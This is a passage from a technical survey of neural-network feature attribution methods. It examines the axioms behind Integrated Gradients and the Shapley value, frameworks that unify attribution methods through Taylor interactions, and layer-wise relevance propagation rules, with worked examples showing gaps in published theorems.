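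The first claim came from the theory of cost sharing, in which economists divide the cost of a joint project among its users. Each xᵢ is one user's demand, f(x) is the total cost, and the scores are the users' bills. IG uses the same formula as a method Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, and a theorem by Eric Friedman (2004) characterises path methods for cost sharing. Sundararajan and colleagues gave no proof, but wrote that Friedman's theorem carries over because cost sharing corresponds to attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

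Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to deep networks. The theorem covers smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when a demand rises, and it requires every bill to be nonnegative. Many networks are not smooth everywhere, their output can fall when a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. The requirement of nonnegative bills matters most because it excludes paths that double back.

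In the running example, suppose such a path first makes one full lap around the unit square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then goes to (1, 1) by moving x₁ first. On the lap, x₂ rises while x₁ is 1, which adds 1 to x₂'s score. Then x₁ falls while x₂ is 1, which subtracts 1 from x₁'s score. The rest of the lap adds nothing, and the final stretch adds another 1 to x₂'s score, so the scores are (−1, 2). A second lap makes them (−2, 3). Both methods satisfy all four axioms but give x₁ a negative score, even though raising x₁ never lowers g.

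Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Methods whose paths include laps violate this axiom. The only methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

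The proof reduces a general smooth function to one that Friedman's theorem covers. On a bounded region the slopes of f are bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function makes the sum non-decreasing. For example, −x₁x₂ falls as x₁ rises, but x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ never falls on the unit square. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum and to the linear function separately. By linearity, subtracting the linear function's attributions from the sum's attributions gives the attributions for f.

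This theorem excludes occlusion and Gradient×Input but leaves a large family of methods. The family includes the two edge paths and their weighted averages, so for g the theorem permits every split from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Lundstrom and colleagues also conjectured that the original four axioms characterise averages over all paths of bounded length, including those that turn back, but they gave neither a proof nor a counterexample.

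The same gap affects Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem that proportionality singles out IG. To prove it, they write f as the difference of two non-decreasing functions and treat the scores for each as cost shares. Their axioms don't guarantee that these scores are non-negative, so this theorem needs non-decreasing positivity too.

### Symmetry and the straight line

The second step of the 2017 argument also has a gap, because the symmetry axiom applies only to features that have the same baseline value and the same input value. For two such features, Lerma and Lucas prove that a path on which features always move toward their input values must keep the two values equal throughout. If the values ever differed, they could construct a function that is symmetric in the two features but for which their scores differ.

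This result does determine the scores for g at (1, 1), even though g is not symmetric. In a path method, the path depends only on the baseline and the input, not on the model. The symmetric functions force the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) onto the diagonal, which gives g the scores (2/3, 1/3).

When the input values differ, the path is free to bend. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, one counterexample moves each feature at a rate that depends on its distance from the baseline:

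γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

This follows the straight line when the distances are equal, so symmetry holds, but it curves when they are unequal. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1/2) with a zero baseline, it gives attributions of (0.4, 0.1), while IG gives (0.25, 0.25). Lerma and Lucas found similar counterexamples but still preferred the straight line, because it is the simplest path and they saw no reason to use another.

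*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the integration path to the model to reduce noise in the scores, and proves that the method satisfies symmetry. But because each model gets its own path, the scores for a sum of two models may not equal the sum of their scores, so the method does not satisfy linearity.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. We can then rescale any problem so that every feature moves from 0 to 1. Symmetry requires the rescaled path to be the diagonal, which becomes the straight line from baseline to input when we undo the rescaling. Among methods that use a single monotone path, IG is therefore the only one that satisfies both axioms.

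The words "single path" exclude the Shapley value, which satisfies both axioms as an average over many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017 and objected mainly to the amount of computation. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000! pixel orderings, while IG needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. They also worried that mixtures of input and baseline could look unlike anything in the training data. Saving computation is a good practical reason to use one path, but it is not evidence that the scores are more faithful.

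### Four ways to single out IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four uniqueness theorems for IG, including the one about single paths. They work with two classes of functions. The smaller class is the analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point and include networks built from smooth activations such as the sigmoid. The larger class adds networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), and therefore networks with max-pooling.

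| Axioms that single out IG | Analytic functions | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes, where IG exists |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Yes | Yes, where IG exists |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Yes | Only with non-decreasing positivity or a restated monotonicity axiom, and where IG exists |
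| Prescribed scores for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | Yes | No |

Proportionality is easiest to understand as a rule for paying investors. If two people invest x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and their joint return is (x₁ + x₂)³, they have 64 to divide. Under IG they receive 16 and 48, in proportion to their investments, while under the Shapley value they receive 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

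Symmetric monotonicity is the most informative of the extra axioms. It compares a feature's score in one model with any feature's score in any other model. If the slope for the first feature is nowhere greater than the slope for the second, the first feature's score per unit of change from the baseline must not be greater either. If the slopes are equal everywhere, the scores per unit must be equal.

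The axiom determines the attribution of g. The slope of g in x₂ is x₁², which is also the slope of x₁³/3 in x₁. Since x₁³/3 depends only on x₁, completeness and dummy give x₁ a score of 1/3 for that function at (1, 1). Both features move by one unit, so x₂ must also get 1/3 in g, and completeness leaves 2/3 for x₁. The Shapley value breaks the axiom because it gives x₂ a score of 1/2 in g.

The last theorem in the table starts from an assumption closer to its conclusion. It requires credit for a product of powers to be split in proportion to the exponents, which directly gives (2/3, 1/3) for g, and extends this rule to all analytic functions through their Taylor series. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this split equitable for a function such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and call an equal split naive, but neither this judgment nor the theorem gives an independent reason to count the square in g.

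The qualification "where IG exists" is necessary because a path can run along a kink. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with bounded slopes that are differentiable at almost every point of the path. They point out that continuity and differentiability almost everywhere, which Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed were sufficient, are not enough. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails Lerma and Lucas's condition at (1, 1) with a zero baseline because the path follows the diagonal, where the function has a kink at every point.

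Software still returns an answer there. Common libraries treat the slope of a ReLU unit as 0 when its input is 0. If a network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the software returns (0, 1), and if it computes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, the software returns (1, 0). Both networks compute the same function, so the different answers violate implementation invariance. Such ties can also occur in image classifiers, because a convolutional layer sends equal values to the max-pooling layer in a uniformly coloured region, at every point on the path from a black baseline.

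Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, away from such ties, the scores of a ReLU network are the limit of the scores of smooth networks in which ever sharper curves replace the ReLU units. The scores can still jump between nearby inputs. For max(x₁, x₂), IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1), while the Shapley value changes only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn prove more generally that the rate at which IG changes with the input can be unbounded in networks with ReLU units, but is bounded when the gradient's rate of change is bounded.

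### Why each method can be the only one

According to *AttributionLab* (2023), only the Shapley value satisfies dummy, symmetry, linearity and completeness. IG also satisfies four properties with these names. Both statements are correct, because dummy and symmetry are defined in terms of v for the Shapley value and in terms of f for IG.

The function f(x) = x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ distinguishes the two versions of dummy. For the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the second term is zero at every corner because x₁ is 0 or 1 there. So x₁ is a dummy in v, and the Shapley values are (0, 1). But f does depend on x₁ between the corners, and IG gives (−1/6, 7/6). The score of −1/6 is hard to defend if x₁ is the answer to a yes-or-no question, since values between 0 and 1 never occur. But if x₁ is a rescaled income, ordinary applicants have values in between, and ignoring those values discards information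 about how the model treats income.

The monotonicity theorems show the same difference in its simplest form. Young's theorem makes the Shapley value unique by requiring that a feature's score never fall when its marginal contributions rise. The symmetric monotonicity theorem makes IG unique by requiring nearly the same thing with slopes in place of marginal contributions. Young's theorem therefore counts the change in output when a feature switches from its baseline value to its input value as its contribution, while the other theorem counts the slope at points along the way, and neither justifies its choice.

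Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. They note that no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property, and they expect that other properties, suited to other uses, would rule out IG. They recommend IG for applications where its distinctive axioms are appropriate, so a user has to judge the axioms before the uniqueness theorem can help.

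## Formulas that express many attribution methods at once

Different lists of axioms single out different methods. Some theorists have therefore tried to write many methods as versions of one formula that differ only in a few settings. Such a formula can show why two methods disagree about a prediction. Some researchers also use one to judge which methods are faithful, but that needs a separate argument.

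### What each framework fixes and what it varies

| Framework | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate | A sum with one number for each feature present | How to find the numbers |
| Modified gradient | A feature's change from the baseline times a slope | Where to measure the slope |
| Removal | The comparison of outputs with and without features | Replacement values, the quantity measured, the summary |
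| Local approximation | The fit of a simple model to f | The region and the measure of fit |
| Functional ANOVA with game theory | Effects of single features and of sets | The value function and the share of interactions in each score |
| Taylor terms | The terms of a Taylor series | The share of each term that a feature receives |

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the additive framework in 2017, together with SHAP. In it, the scores are the coefficients of a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for f near one input:

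e(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) count six methods of this form, including LIME and the Shapley value, in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. The form alone does not determine the scores. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 for the other seven sets of present features, and no sum of this form matches all eight outputs. A least-squares fit that weights the eight sets equally gives each feature 1/4, its Banzhaf value, while KernelSHAP's weights give 1/3, its Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee arrived at the Shapley value by also requiring the scores to satisfy properties close to those in Young's theorem.

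Almost any score fits Ancona and colleagues' modified-gradient formula, because dividing a score by the feature's change from the baseline always gives some kind of slope. In the running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, the Shapley value of 1/2 for x₁ is the average of two slopes, 0 along the edge where x₂ is absent and 1 along the edge where x₂ is present.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee developed the removal framework in *Explaining by Removing*. If occlusion and the Shapley value use the same baseline, they differ only in how they summarise the changes in output. IG does not fit this framework because it moves every feature partway toward the baseline instead of removing some completely.

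Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's local approximation framework does include IG. In this framework, an attribution method finds the simple model closest to f in some region. For g, the best linear model has slopes of (2/3, 1/3), the IG scores, if the region is the straight line from baseline to input and closeness is measured by comparing slopes. The slopes are (1/2, 1/2) if the region consists of the four corners and closeness is measured by comparing outputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju also prove that no method can be the best fit in every region, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem.

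Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use functional ANOVA, a technique from statistics, to split a function into a constant, an effect for each feature and an effect for each larger set of features. They then use rules from game theory to determine how much of each set's effect to assign to single features. A pure effect leaves these interactions out of a feature's score, a partial effect such as the Shapley value includes a share of them, and a full effect such as occlusion includes them all.

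The copied-feature example, in which f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, shows how much the two choices affect each other.

| Value function | Pure effects | Shapley values | Full effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |

The model contains no interaction, so with the marginal value function all three rules give the same result. The conditional value function creates an interaction effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2, because the second copy adds no information once the first is present. Fumagalli and colleagues find such effects for any linear model of two correlated, normally distributed features. An interaction effect can therefore come from correlation in the data rather than from the model.

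### Taylor terms at the baseline

Deng and colleagues treat fourteen methods, including several that use gradients, in the most ambitious of these frameworks. They start from a Taylor series, which reconstructs a function from its derivatives at one point. Expanding f at the baseline x′ gives one term for each list of exponents κ = (κ₁, …, κₙ):

f(x) = f(x′) + Σ I(κ)

I(κ) = c(κ) · (x₁ − x′₁)^κ₁ · … · (xₙ − x′ₙ)^κₙ

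The coefficient c(κ) is a partial derivative of f at the baseline, taken κᵢ times in each xᵢ, divided by κ₁! · … · κₙ!. If only κᵢ is above zero, the term involves xᵢ alone, and the sum of all such terms is the independent effect of xᵢ. For a set S of two or more features, the sum of all terms that involve exactly those features is the interaction effect of S. With a zero baseline, g is a single Taylor term with exponents (2, 1), so it has no independent effects and one interaction effect, which equals 1 at (1, 1).

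The interaction effects in Shapley's proof come from the outputs v(S) alone, and game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends. Deng and colleagues prove that they equal the Taylor interaction effects, when v uses the same baseline:

1. To compute v(T), we set every feature outside T to its baseline value.
2. Each Taylor term that involves such a feature now contains a factor of zero and vanishes.
3. Terms that involve only features in T keep their values, so v(T) is f(x′) plus the effects of all sets inside T.
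4. The Harsanyi dividends are the only numbers that add up to v(T) in this way for every T, so the two kinds of effect are equal.

Fumagalli and colleagues show that the effects in their baseline decomposition are these same numbers. They also state that the Taylor series must represent the model at the input, a condition Deng and colleagues leave implicit.

The equality extends to the marginal value function if we average the effects over many baselines, but not to the conditional value function. The copied-feature model f = x₁ has no interaction terms at any baseline, so averaging over baselines cannot produce the conditional interaction of −1/2.

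### The share of each term

Once f is a sum of terms, an attribution method can only decide how much of each term every feature receives. Deng and colleagues derive these shares from the methods' formulas. For a feature that takes part in a term, the three most important results are:

| Method | Share of the term | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/\|S\| | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated Gradients | κᵢ / (κ₁ + … + κₙ) | (2/3, 1/3) |
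| Occlusion | 1 | (1, 1) |

All three give a feature its whole independent effect. The IG share arises because differentiating a term with respect to xᵢ brings down the exponent κᵢ, and integrating along the straight line divides by the total degree.

Deng and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a study room by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3 and the desk and lamp 2/3 each. IG gives the same scores, because every exponent in the interaction is 1. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These scores add up to 9 because occlusion counts the interaction three times.

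As the table shows, the Shapley value and IG must agree if the features in every interaction term have equal exponents, as in x₁x₂ or x₁²x₂², because both methods then split each term equally. Any difference between their scores must come from terms with unequal exponents.

Deng and colleagues also give a shorter formula in which each feature receives a share of the entire interaction effect of S, not of each term. This version cannot express IG, so only the term-by-term formula includes both IG and the Shapley value. For example, the function x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ equals x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂. At (1, 1) its two terms are 1 and −1, so the interaction effect is 0, and both independent effects are also 0. IG gives (1/2 − 2/3, 1/2 − 1/3) = (−1/6, 1/6), which the shorter formula cannot produce because any share of zero is zero.

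Other methods on the list modify these rules. Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines, and Prediction Difference averages occlusion over many replacement values. Occlusion-patch hides a block of pixels and credits each pixel in it with every effect that involves any pixel in the block, so a pixel can receive credit for interactions that don't involve it.

### Three principles and fourteen methods

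Deng and colleagues use the common formula to state three principles of faithful attribution:

- Low approximation error: the scores should account for almost all of the Taylor terms.
- No unrelated allocation: a term should give credit only to features that take part in it.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each term should add up to the whole term.

| Methods | Low error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
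|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, IG, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, Deep SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, Prediction Difference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion-patch | Yes | No | No |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |

Grad-CAM scores locations in a late layer of an image classifier. LRP, Deep Taylor, Deep SHAP and the two DeepLIFT methods pass scores backward from the output, one layer at a time.

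Six methods pass all three tests, but the principles have changed between versions of the framework. An earlier version, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), included complete allocation in the second principle and had a separate principle requiring an unbiased baseline. A baseline was considered biased if some features lie much further from it than others, as white pixels do from a black image. IG failed the 2021 test but passed in 2023, and Grad-CAM did the opposite. In 2021, Deng, Zou and colleagues excused Grad-CAM for ignoring higher-order terms because it explains only the last part of the network, which a linear function can approximate more easily.

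The two versions also expand f at different points, which changes what counts as an interaction. The 2021 version expands around the input. If we expand g at (1, 1) and move to (0, 0), each feature has an independent effect of −1 and their interaction effect is +1, for a total change of −1. Removing either feature alone reduces the output to 0, and the interaction corrects for counting that loss twice. Occlusion uses only the independent effects when we expand from the input, but gives the whole interaction to both features when we expand from the baseline. Both descriptions are correct and give the same scores, (1, 1). The split between independent and interaction effects therefore depends on the expansion point as well as the model.

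Both papers report that methods satisfying more of the principles tend to do better on benchmarks. Because the two lists of principles differ on IG and Grad-CAM, this correlation only weakly supports either list. The 2023 paper used two benchmarks. One was infidelity, the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. The other was the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside a box around the object in the picture. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the box reflects human intuition, which may not match the network's logic, and that methods can do well on both benchmarks without allocating interactions faithfully.

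### The theorem about Gradient×Input

According to Deng and colleagues, Gradient×Input gives each feature only its first-order Taylor term, which their framework calculates from the slope at the baseline. Both slopes of g are 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so under their theorem, the scores should be (0, 0), but the method returns (2, 1).

Gradient×Input does not fit the formula for g in the way the theorem claims, because the proof expands f at the input instead of the baseline, predicts the output at zero from that expansion and reverses the sign. The theorem therefore holds for a linear surrogate, 2x₁ + x₂, which outputs 3 at (1, 1), where g outputs 1.

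A correct entry is easy to derive for a zero baseline, as long as the Taylor series converges near the input. Multiplying the slope of a term by xᵢ gives the term back, times its exponent:

xᵢ · ∂I(κ)/∂xᵢ = κᵢ · I(κ)

Gradient×Input therefore gives feature i a share of κᵢ in every term, which is the IG share without the division by the total degree. For g, the shares are 2 and 1, which match the scores.

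The correction changes two entries in the table of principles. Gradient×Input does use all the Taylor terms, including the higher-order ones. The one principle it fails is now complete allocation, because its shares of a term add up to the term's total degree instead of 1. This is why its scores for g add up to 3.

The entry for LRP-ε has a related problem, because Deng and colleagues derive it from an equivalence with Gradient×Input that holds for ReLU networks, and their Taylor framework does not cover those networks.

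### ReLU networks and the limits of Taylor series

Deng and colleagues note that ReLU networks are not differentiable, so the Taylor expansion does not apply to them. They suggest using softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to gain insight into these networks. The limitation matters because ReLU units are very common in the image classifiers that people explain with these methods.

A Taylor series around the baseline can miss a change in the output. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The function is flat around the baseline, so all its derivatives there are 0 and the Taylor series equals 0 for every x, however many terms it includes. The principle of low approximation error then fails for every method, however it divides the terms among the inputs.

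Replacing ReLU with softplus solves the problem only for gentle curves. Softplus with steepness β is

s(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

and it approaches ReLU as β grows. Its Taylor series at z = 0 converges only for |z| < π/β, because the logarithm has no value at the complex number z = iπ/β, where e^(βz) = −1. The range is about 3.14 for β = 1 and 0.31 for β = 10. For the shifted unit s(x − 1), the series at x = 0 converges up to a distance of √(1 + π²/β²). This distance falls below 2 once β exceeds about 1.8, and it shrinks towards 1, the position of the kink. The closer softplus gets to ReLU, the less of the input space the series covers.

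Other smooth networks have the same difficulty. A sigmoid unit, which outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has a Taylor series at z = 0 that converges only for |z| < π. If the unit's input is 0 for a black baseline image and 4 for the photograph, the series at the baseline diverges for the photograph.

Deng and colleagues' experiment to check their formulas does not test this. They used a small sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits, kept only first- and second-order terms, and obtained errors between 0.8% and 2.7% for all methods except Gradient×Input, whose error was 0. But each baseline was the input image plus random noise, the easiest case for a short Taylor series, rather than a black image.

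Some of the results don't require a series expansion. The Harsanyi dividends depend only on the outputs v(S), which exist for every network. Shapley's proof shows that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the inputs in its set, and subtracting two of these outputs shows that occlusion credits the full dividend to each of those inputs. The results for Occlusion-patch and Prediction Difference also need only outputs.

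The IG share is different, because a kinked function has no exponents to compare. Take ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The outputs are v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 2, so x₂ has an independent effect of 1 and the pair has an interaction effect of 1. The Shapley values are (1/2, 3/2). Along the straight path from the baseline, the unit switches on at α = 1/3 and the gradient is then (1, 2), so IG gives (2/3, 4/3). If x₂ keeps its independent effect, x₁ receives 2/3 of the interaction and x₂ the other 1/3. In a polynomial, this split would mean that x₁ had twice the exponent of x₂. But here every Taylor coefficient at the baseline is zero, and x₂ has the larger weight.

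We can still prove a weaker statement about IG on ReLU networks. For each set S of features, we take the combination of outputs for subsets of S that defines the dividend, and treat it as a function of the input. These functions add up to f, and the function for S depends only on features in S. If IG exists for each of these functions, then by linearity the IG scores of f are the sums of their scores. By dummy, only features in S can get nonzero scores from the function for S, and by completeness those scores add up to its value. IG therefore divides every interaction effect completely among the features in S, but this argument doesn't determine how much each feature receives.

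Taking a limit does not supply that rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's limit extends IG scores from smooth networks to ReLU networks, except at ties, but the Taylor series that would express those scores through exponents stops converging as the smooth networks approach the ReLU network.

### Whether the formula can choose a method

Deng and colleagues argue that a system covering more methods is more likely to reflect the essential factors in attribution. But a system can also cover many methods just because it is flexible. For example, the function g has one Taylor term, which equals 1 at (1, 1), so if both shares can be chosen freely, they can produce any pair of scores, including (17, −4). The informative result from Deng and colleagues is that each share follows a fixed rule, such as 1/|S|, for all models with a convergent series.

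For methods that satisfy linearity, Deng and colleagues' principles restate familiar axioms, although they appear to go further because eight of the fourteen methods fail at least one of them. Each term is itself a small model. Giving no credit to features outside the term is the dummy axiom for that model, and dividing the whole term among its features is completeness. By linearity, the attributions for the terms add up to the attribution for the full model. In 2021, Deng and colleagues themselves called low approximation error similar to completeness.

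The principles therefore have the same weakness as those axioms, and they permit every pair of scores for g that adds up to 1. For example, a rule that gives each interaction term entirely to whichever of its features comes first in the data table passes all three tests, because it accounts for every term, gives nothing to unrelated features and divides each term completely. For g it returns (1, 0), but if we swap the two columns, it gives all the credit to the other feature. Another rule could give x₁ a share of −1 and x₂ a share of 2, which produces the same scores for g as the looping path that Lundstrom and colleagues had to exclude with an extra axiom.

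To select one method, we would need a reason to divide a single term in a particular way. In one theorem, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume the rule that credit is divided in proportion to the exponents and prove that the method must be IG. Deng and colleagues start from IG and derive the rule. The two results show that the rule and IG are equivalent for suitable functions, but neither gives a reason to prefer them to an equal split.

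Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method can satisfy the principles without being ideal, and they recommend choosing a method to suit the task. In 2021 they considered IG more suitable for sharing the returns of a joint investment, and the Shapley value more suitable for an image classifier, where a pixel does not deserve more credit than its neighbour for being brighter.

Their reason needs a qualification, because each feature's share of a term under IG depends on the exponents, not on the feature values. For x₁x₂ at (10, 2), IG and the Shapley value both give each feature 10. In their own example, x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃² at (10, 2, 1), IG gives x₁ about 1,593 and x₂ about 567, while the Shapley value gives both about 1,087. The difference comes mainly from x₁³x₂, a large term in which x₁ has the higher exponent. IG favours bright pixels only if the network's larger terms also have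 higher exponents for those pixels.

Sarpong and Commey draw a more cautious conclusion. They describe additive methods by five choices: a value function, a reference input, a path, a distribution of perturbations, and a conservation rule, which specifies what quantity a method passes backward through the layers. They argue that every method makes such assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them along with the scores. They thus use the framework to describe the available choices. The mathematics supports this use, since each choice can change the scores even when the network stays the same.

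### Results that still lack a proof

None of these frameworks shows that trained networks satisfy the convergence condition with the baselines people use. The condition is easy to check for a single sigmoid unit, but a deep network composes many units, and its series can converge over a shorter distance than that of any single unit. A useful theorem would bound that distance in terms of the weights, or replace the Taylor terms with pieces that exist for every ReLU network and give a rule for dividing them among the inputs.

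For most of the methods that pass scores backward, Deng and colleagues prove their results for one layer at a time, and these results do not automatically extend to the whole network. For example, in a network with hidden unit h = ReLU(2x₁ − 1) and output ReLU(h + x₂ − 1), h, x₂ and the output all rise from 0 to 1 between a zero baseline and the input (1, 1). DeepLIFT Rescale splits a unit's change in proportion to the changes in its weighted inputs, so it gives h and x₂ 1/2 each and passes h's half on to x₁. IG would give the same scores within each layer. Applied to the whole network, however, IG gives (2/3, 1/3), because the output rises only during the last third of the straight path from the baseline to the input, where its slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1. A theorem about entire networks would need a condition that excludes cases like this, or a bound on the difference.

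The layer-by-layer proofs also assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a function to each sum. Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words, instead compute their weights from the input and multiply parts of the same input by them. The results for the Shapley value and occlusion still apply, because they depend only on the network's outputs, but the results for backward methods do not cover attention layers. The exponent rule for IG needs a convergent series here too. With two words to attend to, each attention weight is a sigmoid of the difference between two scores, so its series in that difference converges only over the same limited range as the sigmoid unit's.

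## Rules that pass relevance backward through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output f(x) and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each unit then divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs, and this continues down to the input features. DeepLIFT, published two years later, divides the output's change from a baseline in the same way. Both methods need little more computation than a gradient, but their scores depend on the network's internal structure as well as on the function it computes.

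### One unit with three inputs

Take the unit ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1). Its weighted inputs are 3, 1 and −3, so its output is 1. The basic rule, LRP-0, splits the relevance in proportion to the weighted inputs:

relevance of input i = (weighted input i / sum of weighted inputs) · relevance of the unit

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
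| LRP-ε, with ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

LRP-0 conserves relevance, because the shares add up to what the unit received. But the shares become huge when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero, here from 1 to 1.25, which loses 0.2 of the relevance. The αβ rule splits the positive and negative inputs separately, then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β. Setting α − β = 1 conserves relevance if the unit has inputs of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with only positive inputs would pass on twice what it received. The last rule in the table, also called the z⁺ rule, ignores negative inputs.

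LRP-0 gives the same scores as Gradient×Input if the network contains only linear layers, ReLU units and max-pooling, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf note in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). To see why, suppose a unit's relevance equals its activation times the slope of f with respect to that activation. This holds at the output, where the slope is 1. For an active ReLU unit, the activation equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel, and each input receives its value times the weight times the slope. Summing these over all the units the input feeds gives its value times the slope of f with respect to it. The argument requires ε = 0 and treats each bias (the constant a unit adds to its sum) as an extra input that keeps its share of the relevance, so in a network with biases the feature scores need not add up to f(x).

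DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces a unit's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in the sum inside it. With a baseline of (0, 0, 1), the sum rises from −3 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. The features contribute 3, 1 and 0 to the rise of 4 in the sum, so Rescale gives them 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Multiplying the slopes by the changes in the features would give 3, 1 and 0. These total 4, but the output rises by only 1 because the unit is off for the first three-quarters of the rise in the sum.

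### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Grégoire Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, was meant to give LRP a mathematical foundation. It treats the relevance of each unit as a function of the layer below and approximates it with a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, usually a point where the relevance is zero. An input's share is the slope times its distance from the root. For the unit above, the roots are the points where 3x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ = 0, and different roots lead to different rules:

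| Root point | Scores | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, −3) | LRP-0 |
| (3/4, 3/4, 1) | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | z⁺ |
| (16/19, 18/19, 22/19), the nearest root | (9/19, 1/19, 9/19) | w² |

Raising x₃ lowers the output, but the w² rule gives x₃ a positive score because x₃ is higher at the nearest root than at the input. We can obtain any three scores that add up to 1 by choosing a suitable root. For example, the root (1, 1, 4/3) gives x₃ a score of 1 and the other two variables scores of 0.

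Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined the effect of repeating this step through many layers. They proved that if the roots stay fixed under small changes of the input, the scores take the form of Gradient×Input, with the root in place of the zero baseline. If the roots move with the input, the theory can justify any explanation.

The difference appears in a small network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and f = h₁ + h₂, where f = 2 at (1, 1). We choose the root (5, −5) for the output and zero roots in the layer below.

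- If the root is fixed, the relevances of the hidden units are h₁ − 5 and h₂ + 5. Both have a slope of 1, so the features get (1, 1), the same as Gradient×Input.
- If the root is (5h₁, −5h₂), it is the same point at this input, but the relevances are now −4h₁ and 6h₂. Their slopes are −4 and 6, so the features get (−4, 6).

Deep Taylor requires a root to lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network's slopes don't change, but only recommends that the root be a possible activation. Sixt and Landgraf proved that applying the expansion layer by layer cannot enlarge this region, which is often tiny in a deep network. They computed the roots behind four common rules for 1,000 inputs to a small untrained network. Under every rule, the network's slopes at some roots differed from those at the input, so those roots lay outside the input's region. This refutes a general guarantee,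 but does not establish how often trained networks have the problem. Smooth activation functions would remove the regions, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative whose behaviour nobody understands.

### Rules that ignore the decision

Some backward rules produce almost the same picture whichever class we ask them to explain. Guided backpropagation, for example, computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image.

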